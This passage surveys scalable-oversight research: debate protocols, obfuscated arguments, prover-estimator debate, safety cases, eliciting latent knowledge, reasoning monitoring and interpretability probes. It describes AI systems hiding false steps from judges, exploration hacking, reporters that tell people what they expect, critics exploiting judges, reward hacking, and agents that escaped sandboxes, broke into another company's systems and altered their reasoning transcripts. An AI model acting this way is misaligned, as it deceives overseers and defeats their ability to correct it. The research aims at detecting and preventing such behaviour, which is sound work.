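4. They keep halving the disputed stretch. After 40 rounds it contains a single case, and the proposer is committed to a count of 0 both before and after it.
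5. The judge tests that case, finds that it is unsafe, and rejects the claim.

A lying proposer cannot avoid being caught by giving a false count earlier, because the disputed stretch always begins with a count that both sides accept and ends with one that is wrong, so it must contain a false step. If the critic is the liar, every stretch it disputes is correct and the last case confirms the proposer's count. The verdict doesn't depend on luck or cryptography. The judge reads about 40 numbers and tests one case, while the critic does at most about twice the work of the original sweep.

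Halving works for any calculation that moves step by step from one state to the next, including a simulation of a trillion time steps in which each depends on the one before. Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol saves no work on such a simulation. With halving, the judge still has to read about 40 states, so a judge limited to a million steps can't handle states longer than about 26,000 symbols.

The judge can also settle the last step by asking an engineer. If the accelerator's assessment involves a million judgements and the proposer has misreported one, 20 rounds of halving narrow the dispute to that judgement, and the judge asks one engineer one question. With random spot checks, the judge would have to ask about nearly all the judgements to be confident of finding the misreported one.

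### What the judge has to assume

Debate assumes that the two systems have a reason to oppose each other, that they are equally able, and that one of them is truthful. Chen and colleagues doubt that these assumptions are realistic.

If both systems report a count of 0, there is no disagreement to halve. They might agree because both used a model that leaves out quenching, or because both want the machine built. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would make honesty the winning strategy. That hope depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they presented as something to test and expected to hold in some settings and perhaps not in others.

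A proposer that is much stronger than its critic may tell lies the critic cannot refute. Two copies of the same system are equally able, but they have the same blind spots and would probably find it easier to cooperate.

The judge must also get the last step right, which is hard because a dishonest proposer chooses where to put the false step. It can report true states up to the step that the judge is most likely to misjudge, and false ones from there on. An engineer who would judge 99.9 percent of steps correctly might then be asked only about the other 0.1 percent.

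The judge does not always need to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute about a proof in category theory. Both sides agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that there is only one forgetful functor, and that left adjoints are unique. If one side then denies that there is only one free functor, a judge who knows none of these terms can still see that that side is wrong. Christiano's judge might rule on quantum physics in the same way, without knowing calculus. Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical.

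### How much computing power the debaters need

Irving and colleagues worked out which questions a debate could answer in principle. Let *H* be a quick procedure that the judge can run, where "quick" means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question *q*. A judge working alone can answer questions of the form *H(q)*. If the proposer supplies evidence *x*, the judge can answer "is there an *x* that makes *H(q, x)* true?", which is the class NP. If the critic may reply with *y*, the question becomes "is there an *x* that survives every possible *y*?" Each further exchange adds another layer:

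$$\exists x_0\ \forall x_1\ \exists x_2 \cdots\ H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

If the number of exchanges can also grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE (DEBATE = PSPACE). Interactive proofs with a single proposer reach the same class, but the debate result relativises, meaning it still holds when the computation can consult an oracle.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. A real critic might know that a refutation exists but be unable to compute it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this assumption for the honest side. In its protocols, the honest debater does only slightly more work than the calculation takes, and still wins against a liar with unlimited computing power. Halving is one of these protocols. In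 another, the proposer writes out the whole calculation, the critic points to one wrong step, and the judge reads only that step and the entries it depends on.

The table compares the protocols, leaving out constant factors. *T* is the number of steps in the calculation, *S* is the size of its state, *l* is the length of a question put to a person, and *K* measures how sensitive the result is to people's answers.

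| Protocol | Honest debater's work | Liar's power | Judge's work | Questions put to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Unlimited | Unlimited | A fixed power of the question's length | No separate limit |
| Halving | *T* log *T* | Unlimited | *S* log *T* | Constant |
| Pointing to one step | *T* log *T* | Unlimited | *l* log *T* | Constant |
| Pointing to one step, with uncertain answers | *K*²*T* log *T* | Unlimited | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

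The last row covers human judgements, which vary from person to person. Suppose an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude studies with clear flaws. For one study, the proposer estimates that three quarters of raters would see a flaw. If the critic objects, the judge puts the question to raters, and the proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters. Both debaters also contribute random numbers that settle each uncertain step. Otherwise the proposer could pick outcomes that are each plausible but together lead to a very unlikely result.

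*K* is the most the final probability can change per unit change in the probabilities of people's answers. If the accelerator is safe only when all of a million judgements are favourable, *K* can be about a million, and *K*² is far more questions than there are judgements. Debate can therefore catch a danger that depends on one judgement with little effort when the engineers' answers are definite, but not when they are uncertain. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect 192 × 150² × ln 100 (roughly 20 million) answers about the disputed step. The constants presumably made the proof simpler, and a practical version would need fewer answers.

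These protocols also assume that the debaters can write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short. The debaters could instead write out only the disputed part, splitting a claim into smaller claims and expanding one at a time. But then both debaters may be unable to tell where a false claim fails.

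### A false step that neither side can find

The critic won the dispute over the sweep because it knew the true count at every point. Suppose instead that the proposer defends the accelerator with an argument of a million steps, exactly one of which is false, and that neither side knows which. The critic is sure that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because it has learned from many examples how such machines fail. But each time the judge asks which half of the remaining steps contains the mistake, the critic can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so the judge almost always ends up looking at a true step and the proposer wins.

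In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number designed to be hard to factor. A quick test shows that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but if an honest debater could always tell which one, it could factor RSA-2048.

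Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing. They were more worried by debates about physics questions in front of human judges. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

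The debater can pick a smaller claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if its answer is wrong, then argue that the claim is true and supports the answer. After repeating this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support almost anything.

The judge cannot solve the problem by changing its decision rule. In both a sound argument and an obfuscated one, the proposer says that every step is probably right, and the critic says that there is a mistake it can't locate. If the judge accepts whenever the critic fails to find the mistake, it will accept obfuscated arguments. If it rejects instead, a dishonest critic can defeat every long, honest argument by making the same claim. Checking steps at random barely helps, since the judge would have to check 990,000 of the million steps for a 99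 percent chance of finding the false one.

An honest proposer could win by convincing the judge that the critic would have found any mistake. But the proposer may not know whether the critic would have, or may know it only from experience that it can't put into an argument. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the mistake in Kempe's proof, so failing to find a mistake can be very weak evidence that there is none.

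Barnes and Christiano found remedies for simpler tricks. For example, when a debater made an ambiguous statement and later claimed to have meant something else, they let its opponent question a copy of the debater saved before the dispute moved on. But they had no remedy for obfuscation, and they concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. The arguments for many important decisions meet neither condition. An expert is often justified in being 90 percent confident but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

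### Prover-estimator debate

The critic's difficulty is that it must point to the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, ask it only to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong. The proposer is the *prover* and the critic is the *estimator*:

1. The proposer answers the question, for example "safe", and the critic gives a probability that this is the right answer.
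2. The proposer says whether the critic's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits its claim into a few smaller claims that together would establish it.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of the others.
4. A random draw from these probabilities decides which of the smaller claims count as true for scoring. The proposer gains points if it correctly said in which direction the critic's earlier probability was out of line with the new ones. The critic loses the same number of points.
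5. The proposer picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. When the claim is simple enough, the judge checks it, and the true answer takes the place of the random draw.

The proposer's score in each round is

$$w \cdot a \cdot (v - p),$$

where *p* is the critic's probability for the claim under discussion, and *v* is 1 if the draw supports the claim and 0 if it does not. The proposer's verdict on *p* sets *a*, which is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The weight *w* grows from round to round, so that a critic who lies early and gets caught later loses more than it gained.

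Suppose the proposer splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The critic can say that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each part has a 90 percent chance of being true and the whole claim has none. These estimates are consistent. The proposer must then pick one part and dispute its 90 percent estimate. If it says the estimate is too low and the judge checks that part, the proposer gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. If the proposer splits the part again and hides the flaw in the same way, the critic's estimates will typically be off by only about 0.01.

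The proposer also earns a small reward at the start, which is higher if the critic's first estimate agrees with the proposer's answer. A good critic's estimates match the truth on average, so the proposer earns more by answering correctly. The proposer therefore gains nothing by hiding a flaw, even one that nobody can find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy the proposer might use, the critic has a reply of this kind that takes only moderately more computing power. But the critic's work grows by a factor of more than eight for each extra part in a split, so the proposer has to divide each claim into only a few parts. The proof shows only that a good critic exists. Its method for constructing one requires the right answers, so in practice training would have to find the critic some other way.

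The guarantee is also an average over many questions. It gives the debaters a reason to learn to answer correctly, and if training goes well, the trained proposer will be right about nearly all the questions, but it could still be wrong about one particular accelerator.

### When one weak link changes the conclusion

An honest proposer can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each of its parts has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong,

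$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a majority still do until a quarter of those favourable studies turn out to be flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that *ρ* is 4 in this case. They expect *ρ* to be small in science and law, which often combine many uncertain pieces of evidence in this way.

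When every part must be true, *ρ* equals the number of parts. Suppose the accelerator's million judgements all have to be favourable, and the proposer splits the list in half 20 times. Each split has *ρ* = 2, so the difference in reward between honesty and lying roughly halves at every level. After 20 levels, training would need on the order of a million debates to get a useful signal, which is no better than picking a judgement at random.

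The critic can still defeat an obfuscated argument, so instability does not help a liar. It does prevent the judge from accepting some true claims, which means the protocol stays sound on average but is no longer complete. That is the better way to fail when the plan is dangerous. However, a safety review in which every component must pass is naturally an unstable argument, so the judge could refuse many good machines.

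Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use probabilities for the rest. A mathematical proof is extremely unstable, since one false line can invalidate it, but a proof-checking program can verify every line. Machine-checked proofs would help with the accelerator's valve logic, though probably not with thousands of opinions about welds.

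The exact definition of stability matters. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Three of the authors found and fixed the mistake.

### Experiments up to 2024

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that sees only six pixels, like the one Guan and colleagues later used as an oracle. Given six randomly chosen pixels, it is right 59.4 percent of the time. An honest player and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, and the judge chose correctly between the two digits for 88.9 percent of images. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, this fell to 74.4 percent. The players could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them, which made the honest player's task easier than it would be in a verbal argument.

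Later experiments used reading comprehension, and their results depended on whether the judge could see the text. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helped judges when only the debaters could read the passage. The advantage weakened when the judge could read it too, which suggests that the debaters were partly just supplying quotations. A 2024 study of mathematics, coding and logic questions, where the judge could see the whole problem, found smaller gains. The experiments without hidden text are the relevant ones for a verifier that sees the entire plan but cannot understand it.

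### Weak AI judges of stronger models

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on problems that the judge could see in full. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or visual logic problem, and an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the proposer defends its solution with no critic. They scored the judge out of 100 with a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions.

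| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in the judge's score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
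| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the judge approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many right ones as before. A verifier of dangerous plans would want this improvement most. Nearly all of it came from a single critique, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

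Across five pairings of critic and judge, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judges did much less checking of their own once a critic was involved. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a verifier could measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

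In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing. With the weakest judges, accuracy was 6.3 percent higher on average than with debate, but with two stronger sets of judges it was 3.7 and 2.8 percent lower. These results come from a single pair of models. A weak judge may well find an agreed explanation easier to follow, but a procedure that encourages the critic to agree could also help a dishonest proposer.

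### Human judges

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic.

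Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate. It went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among those who questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, but this change was not statistically significant. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussing the debate as a group did not improve accuracy further.

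So debate improved people's judgement, but a single judge was still wrong more than 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People were more reliable when they were confident, but even when they rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100, only 74 percent of their judgements were right. These error rates are too high to justify approving an irreversible plan.

Results for AI judges varied. When the researchers gave the models no prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after it read the debates, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The larger models were still much more accurate than the people because they had more background knowledge of the topics. Reading a debate can therefore make a judge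 less accurate, and the weakest judges may be the most at risk.

### Training against a judge

A system that has trained for thousands of rounds to win over a judge is more dangerous than one that has only been told to argue. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied such training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, kept fixed during training, judged its answers correct. They used the right answers only to measure the results.

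Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. When the researchers also trained the model to act as a critic, the judge's reliability stayed about the same for much longer, and the model's accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained on the true answers. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point higher peak, because someone who doesn't know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

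The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to such manipulation unless someone restricts the players, but acknowledge that a short limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. A similar experiment by another group in 2026 also increased accuracy, but its critic learned to win with false objections. A critic like this would cause the accelerator's verifier to reject good plans.

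### A safety case based on debate

A *safety case* is a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate training. Its example is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. One copy answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. Another runs experiments in an isolated data centre for about 12 hours and sends back a report, after which the company resets the data centre.

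The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that fraction small.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm while making mistakes at that rate.

Each claim depends on something researchers have not yet established. The first could fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a system avoids certain successful strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them. A critic might know a strong objection to a design and never raise it. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting this but say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. The second claim needs human judges who reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them, and a protocol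 that defeats obfuscated arguments. For the protocol, Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, which depends on its stability assumption. They do not think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

The fourth claim excludes the accelerator because Buhl and colleagues assume a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions do little damage before further training corrects the system. If debate keeps the error rate at one in a thousand, a company can discard a few false research reports, but a verifier that approves one disastrous machine has no chance to learn from the mistake. Buhl and colleagues discuss ways to extend the argument to high-stakes decisions, but their main case does not cover them.

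*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this kind of safety case for a different reason. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment safety cases mostly serve to justify a system after it is built. For the accelerator, the older practice would mean starting the debate while the design can still change. The critic's objections could then lead engineers to add a relief valve or a sensor, even if the judge could not tell whether every objection was right.

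## Finding out what the proposer knows about its plan

A debate exposes a danger only if the critic knows about it, and the proposer may know of a danger that no critic does. For example, it may have calculated that the accelerator's magnets will quench at full power. A verifier that cannot repeat the calculation can still try to find out what the proposer expects to happen. Researchers have looked for ways to reward a proposer for telling the truth and ways to read what it knows from its internal state.

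### Informed oversight

Christiano described the informed oversight problem in 2016. An overseer scores an agent's actions, and training makes high-scoring actions more common. In his example, the agent is supposed to create original art. The agent knows whether it copied a picture from an obscure painting, but an overseer who has never seen the painting does not. If copying is easier than inventing, training on the overseer's scores will teach the agent to plagiarize.

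Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a condition that rules this out. Let *U*(*y*) be the true value of an action *y*, and *B*(*y*) the overseer's score. The agent must be unable to foresee any error in the score, so that by its own reckoning

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[\,U(y) - B(y)\,\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every action } y.$$

For the best-scoring action to also be the best action as far as the agent can tell, the overseer has to know whatever the agent knows about the action. Seeing everything the agent sees is not enough, because the agent may have drawn conclusions that the overseer missed. The overseer needs to know which facts the agent has picked up, but does not have to understand how the agent works.

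An overseer more intelligent than the agent may still not know what the agent knows about its plan. Arbital's example uses a one-way function, such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Suppose the agent must produce a string by applying the function to some text that begins with 111. A much cleverer overseer who sees only the string cannot tell whether the agent did this or typed random characters. If the agent did apply the function, it can prove this by revealing the text.

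Suppose the task is to produce a string that does not come from any short text of this sort. An honest agent picks a string at random but cannot prove that it meets the requirement. A dishonest agent applies the function to a short text and hands over a string that looks just as random. A comment under the entry notes that in this case a short proof exists only when the answer is bad. Safety claims are often like this, so the verifier somehow has to get the proposer to volunteer the arguments against its own plan.

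Christiano suggested adding a reward for informative explanations to the score for the action. But an explanation that exposes a flaw lowers the action's score, so the agent will keep quiet about flaws or choose actions because they are easy to explain. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, proposes scoring the action before reading the explanation, and rewarding only information that the overseer could not have worked out from earlier explanations. An agent with a bad plan that looks good then does best by presenting the plan and immediately explaining its flaw. If it tries the same trick again, the overseer recognises it and rewards neither the plan nor the explanation.

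This would be safe only if the overseer scored plans before anyone acted on them. Saunders also notes that the agent might learn a trick some time before it learns to explain it. The method fails when the overseer learns nothing about other cases from the explanation of a trick.

Another of his proposals, *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, relies on heavy penalties for concealment that the overseer rarely detects. It assumes that the overseer can describe a set of hints, at least one of which would expose whatever the agent is hiding. If there are *N* hints and the overseer tries one at random, it catches a dishonest agent at least one time in *N*. Honesty then pays if

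$$\frac{P}{N} > g,$$

where *P* is the penalty and *g* is what the agent gains by concealment. When the hint is which of the accelerator's 2⁴⁰ cases to test, the penalty must be over a trillion times the gain. The agent would almost certainly never experience the penalty in training, so it would have to understand the rule and believe it. Saunders lists this as an assumption.

### The vault and the two reporters

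The remaining option is to look inside the agent. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train an AI to report its *latent knowledge*, meaning what its internal state represents but its outputs may not reveal.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of machinery. Its predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. The AI searches for sequences whose predicted video looks good to people. Many are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera films a fake. The predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Adding more cameras would help for a while, but the AI would still be searching for plans that fool them.

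Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer. They hope it will also answer honestly in cases they cannot judge.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* finds what the predictor's state implies about the diamond and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator looks for the point where the diamond is. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

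Write *zᵢ* for the predictor's state in training case *i*, and *yᵢ* for the answer a person gave. A reporter *r* has the training error

$$L(r) = \text{the number of cases in which } r(z_i) \neq y_i.$$

If people label every case correctly, both reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, have an error of 0. But if people mislabel 20 cases out of 10,000, the direct translator's answers differ from the labels in those 20 cases. The human simulator's answers match the wrong labels too, so its error is still 0 and training favours it.

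For the accelerator, the predictor might forecast the readings in the control room. If the engineers have forgotten about quenching, a human simulator will report that the helium tank will hold, because the engineers would conclude this from the readings. It will report this even if the predictor has calculated the heat from a quench.

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to get the direct translator. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. For each of the main families of proposals, ARC described ways that training could still produce a bad reporter.

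| Proposal | How a bad reporter could get round it |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | It uses the state as a random number to pick one of the stories that a person would find consistent with the video |
| Reward answers that help another AI reconstruct the state | It hides information in its phrasing, or in answers that people cannot check |
| Penalise large changes in the answer when the state changes slightly | The state may be a list of sentences, in which adding the word "not" changes everything |
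| Penalise the reporter for using many parts of the state | Working out what a person will believe may take fewer parts than working out the truth |
| Compress the state before the reporter sees it | The most efficient compression may keep only what a person would believe |

The counterexamples describe what could happen, and some need pessimistic assumptions. ARC was looking for a method that works in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample was enough to reject a proposal. Real training might well find the direct translator, because the predictor already represents what is going on, and translating that may be the simplest way to answer. But the counterexamples show that a reporter with a perfect record on easy questions could still be a human simulator, which is a serious problem for a verifier that has only that record to go on.

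### Can a supervisor judge plans unlike any it has seen?

Christiano defended a design of this kind in a conversation with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, on 11 December 2022, transcribed as *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*. He described a planner that proposes actions and a supervisor that answers people's questions about them. A single model produces both, and both learn from the same data. For example, people might ask what will happen to a room's temperature if they switch on a machine, and the supervisor might give a 30 percent chance that it falls and a 70 percent chance that it stays the same. People use such answers to score the planner, and they score the supervisor by questioning it further and comparing its answers with alternatives.

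Alfour asked how anyone could know that the supervisor's answers would be good for plans that could end the world, since nobody can test such plans by carrying them out. He imagined a supervisor that helps people judge plans up to a day ahead. The planner then learns to plan years ahead and recommends something disastrous, and the people and their supervisor approve it.

Christiano asked how the planner had learned this without carrying out plans that take years. He suggested that it might have used deductive reasoning, or practised a method on a few steps that also works for many. He argued that the supervisor could benefit from the same mechanism, whatever it was. Alfour suggested that the planner might learn by trial and error, for example by looking up ten teaching techniques online and finding that only the tenth works. Christiano replied that the supervisor would see the results of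 all ten trials. If the planner wanted to use a tool, the supervisor could give that choice a low score beforehand, and if the planner used the tool anyway, both would see the output.

This is a good answer to the claim that the supervisor must fall behind. An unfamiliar plan is unfamiliar to both parts of the model, and Alfour never identified a skill that only the planner could acquire. But this doesn't show that the supervisor will tell people what the planner knows. Christiano expected the supervisor's answers to be at least as accurate as the planner's implicit beliefs, because training could always produce a supervisor that reports those beliefs, and would produce a different one only if it scored better. A human simulator does score better whenever people are wrong, and people are most likely to be wrong about plans unlike any they have seen. Christiano knew about this gap, and said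 his own work concentrated on cases where the planner implicitly understands a consequence and the supervisor doesn't use that understanding.

Alfour's deeper worry was that the model's beliefs would matter less as it relied more on notes, tools and other programs. Christiano thought this only shifted the problem. He argued that if people can align the planner, it will try to keep any successor it builds safe, and people can score its decision to build one. If they cannot align the planner, the problem began before it built a successor. But both agreed that a model with something as simple as pencil and paper can do kinds of thinking that it cannot do alone. Christiano accepted that such a system could deliberately disempower everyone "without having any kind of internal representation of that fact". He broadly agreed that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, would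 not help with this risk.

The accelerator's proposer would surely use simulation software. Evidence of a quench might be in one of the software's output files but never reach the model, so a verifier would have to search those files too.

### Reading what the proposer writes

Current AI systems usually write out some reasoning before they act, and a verifier can learn a lot by reading it. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that its program for monitoring written reasoning was not running at the time, and that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been.

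The investigation also showed how such evidence can be unreliable. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. The agents had believed that a scorer would read these transcripts and had researched ways to fake, edit or delete them. METR found successful alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR could not rule out having missed better ones. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions any examination of the model's internal activity, and METR could not question the main model involved.

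Even an unaltered transcript may leave out most of the thinking. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, a verifier will learn less from what a proposer writes while the plans get harder to check.

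Lindsey's team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work. It now focuses on research that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model never puts into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team wrote that most existing techniques work poorly with large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. Any proposer capable of designing the accelerator would probably involve all three.

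### Reading the proposer's internal state

As a language model works, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to recognise some property of the model's thinking from these numbers. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking, which means earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating, and their probes can detect it while the model is running.

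Researchers train such probes on labelled examples. Nobody has labelled examples of accelerators that secretly destroy their surroundings, so a verifier would have to train a probe on other kinds of concealment and hope that it also detects this kind. The vault's reporter likewise has to generalize from easy cases to hard ones.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose individual neurons, a network's basic units, without using labelled examples. They looked at what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on examples. They also studied methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model that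 fails to answer a question may therefore still hold the answer, so a verifier should not treat a proposer's claim not to know something as proof.

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to hold a secret and not reveal it, then test whether a tool can find the secret. They can measure the tool's success because they know what they planted. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested one on models that had each been trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best rival interpretability tool. A verifier using the oracle would still have missed about four secrets in five, and a flaw in a machine is a much more complex secret than a single word.

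A more recent tool avoids training on human answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together:

1. The first copy, the verbaliser *V*, receives an activation *h* from the original model and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor *R*, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation.
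3. Training rewards both copies for making the result *R*(*V*(*h*)) as close as possible to *h*.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this method to examine the model. They found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they confirmed the findings with other techniques. In a separate benchmark, AI auditors investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Auditors with this method did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

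Nobody rewards the verbaliser for writing what people expect to read, so it has no obvious reason to become a human simulator. But the method closely resembles a proposal from ARC's contest, which was to reward answers that help another AI reconstruct the state. ARC's objection to that proposal applies here too, because the two copies could develop a private code in which word choice carries information that a human reader misses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, but they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

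Other tools give a verifier clues about what to ask. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they describe the results as preliminary. If the lens detected the concept of quenching but the proposer's written case never mentioned it, the verifier would know to ask about quenching but would not know what the proposer had concluded about it.

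### How much of a network people can read

These tools might improve quickly if neural networks are easier to understand than most researchers thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, Goodfire, October 2026) argues that they are. Many researchers believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so anyone studying a network would have to untangle it first. Cammarata helped find the evidence for this but now thinks that he and others misread it. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function. About 7 percent have two related functions, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

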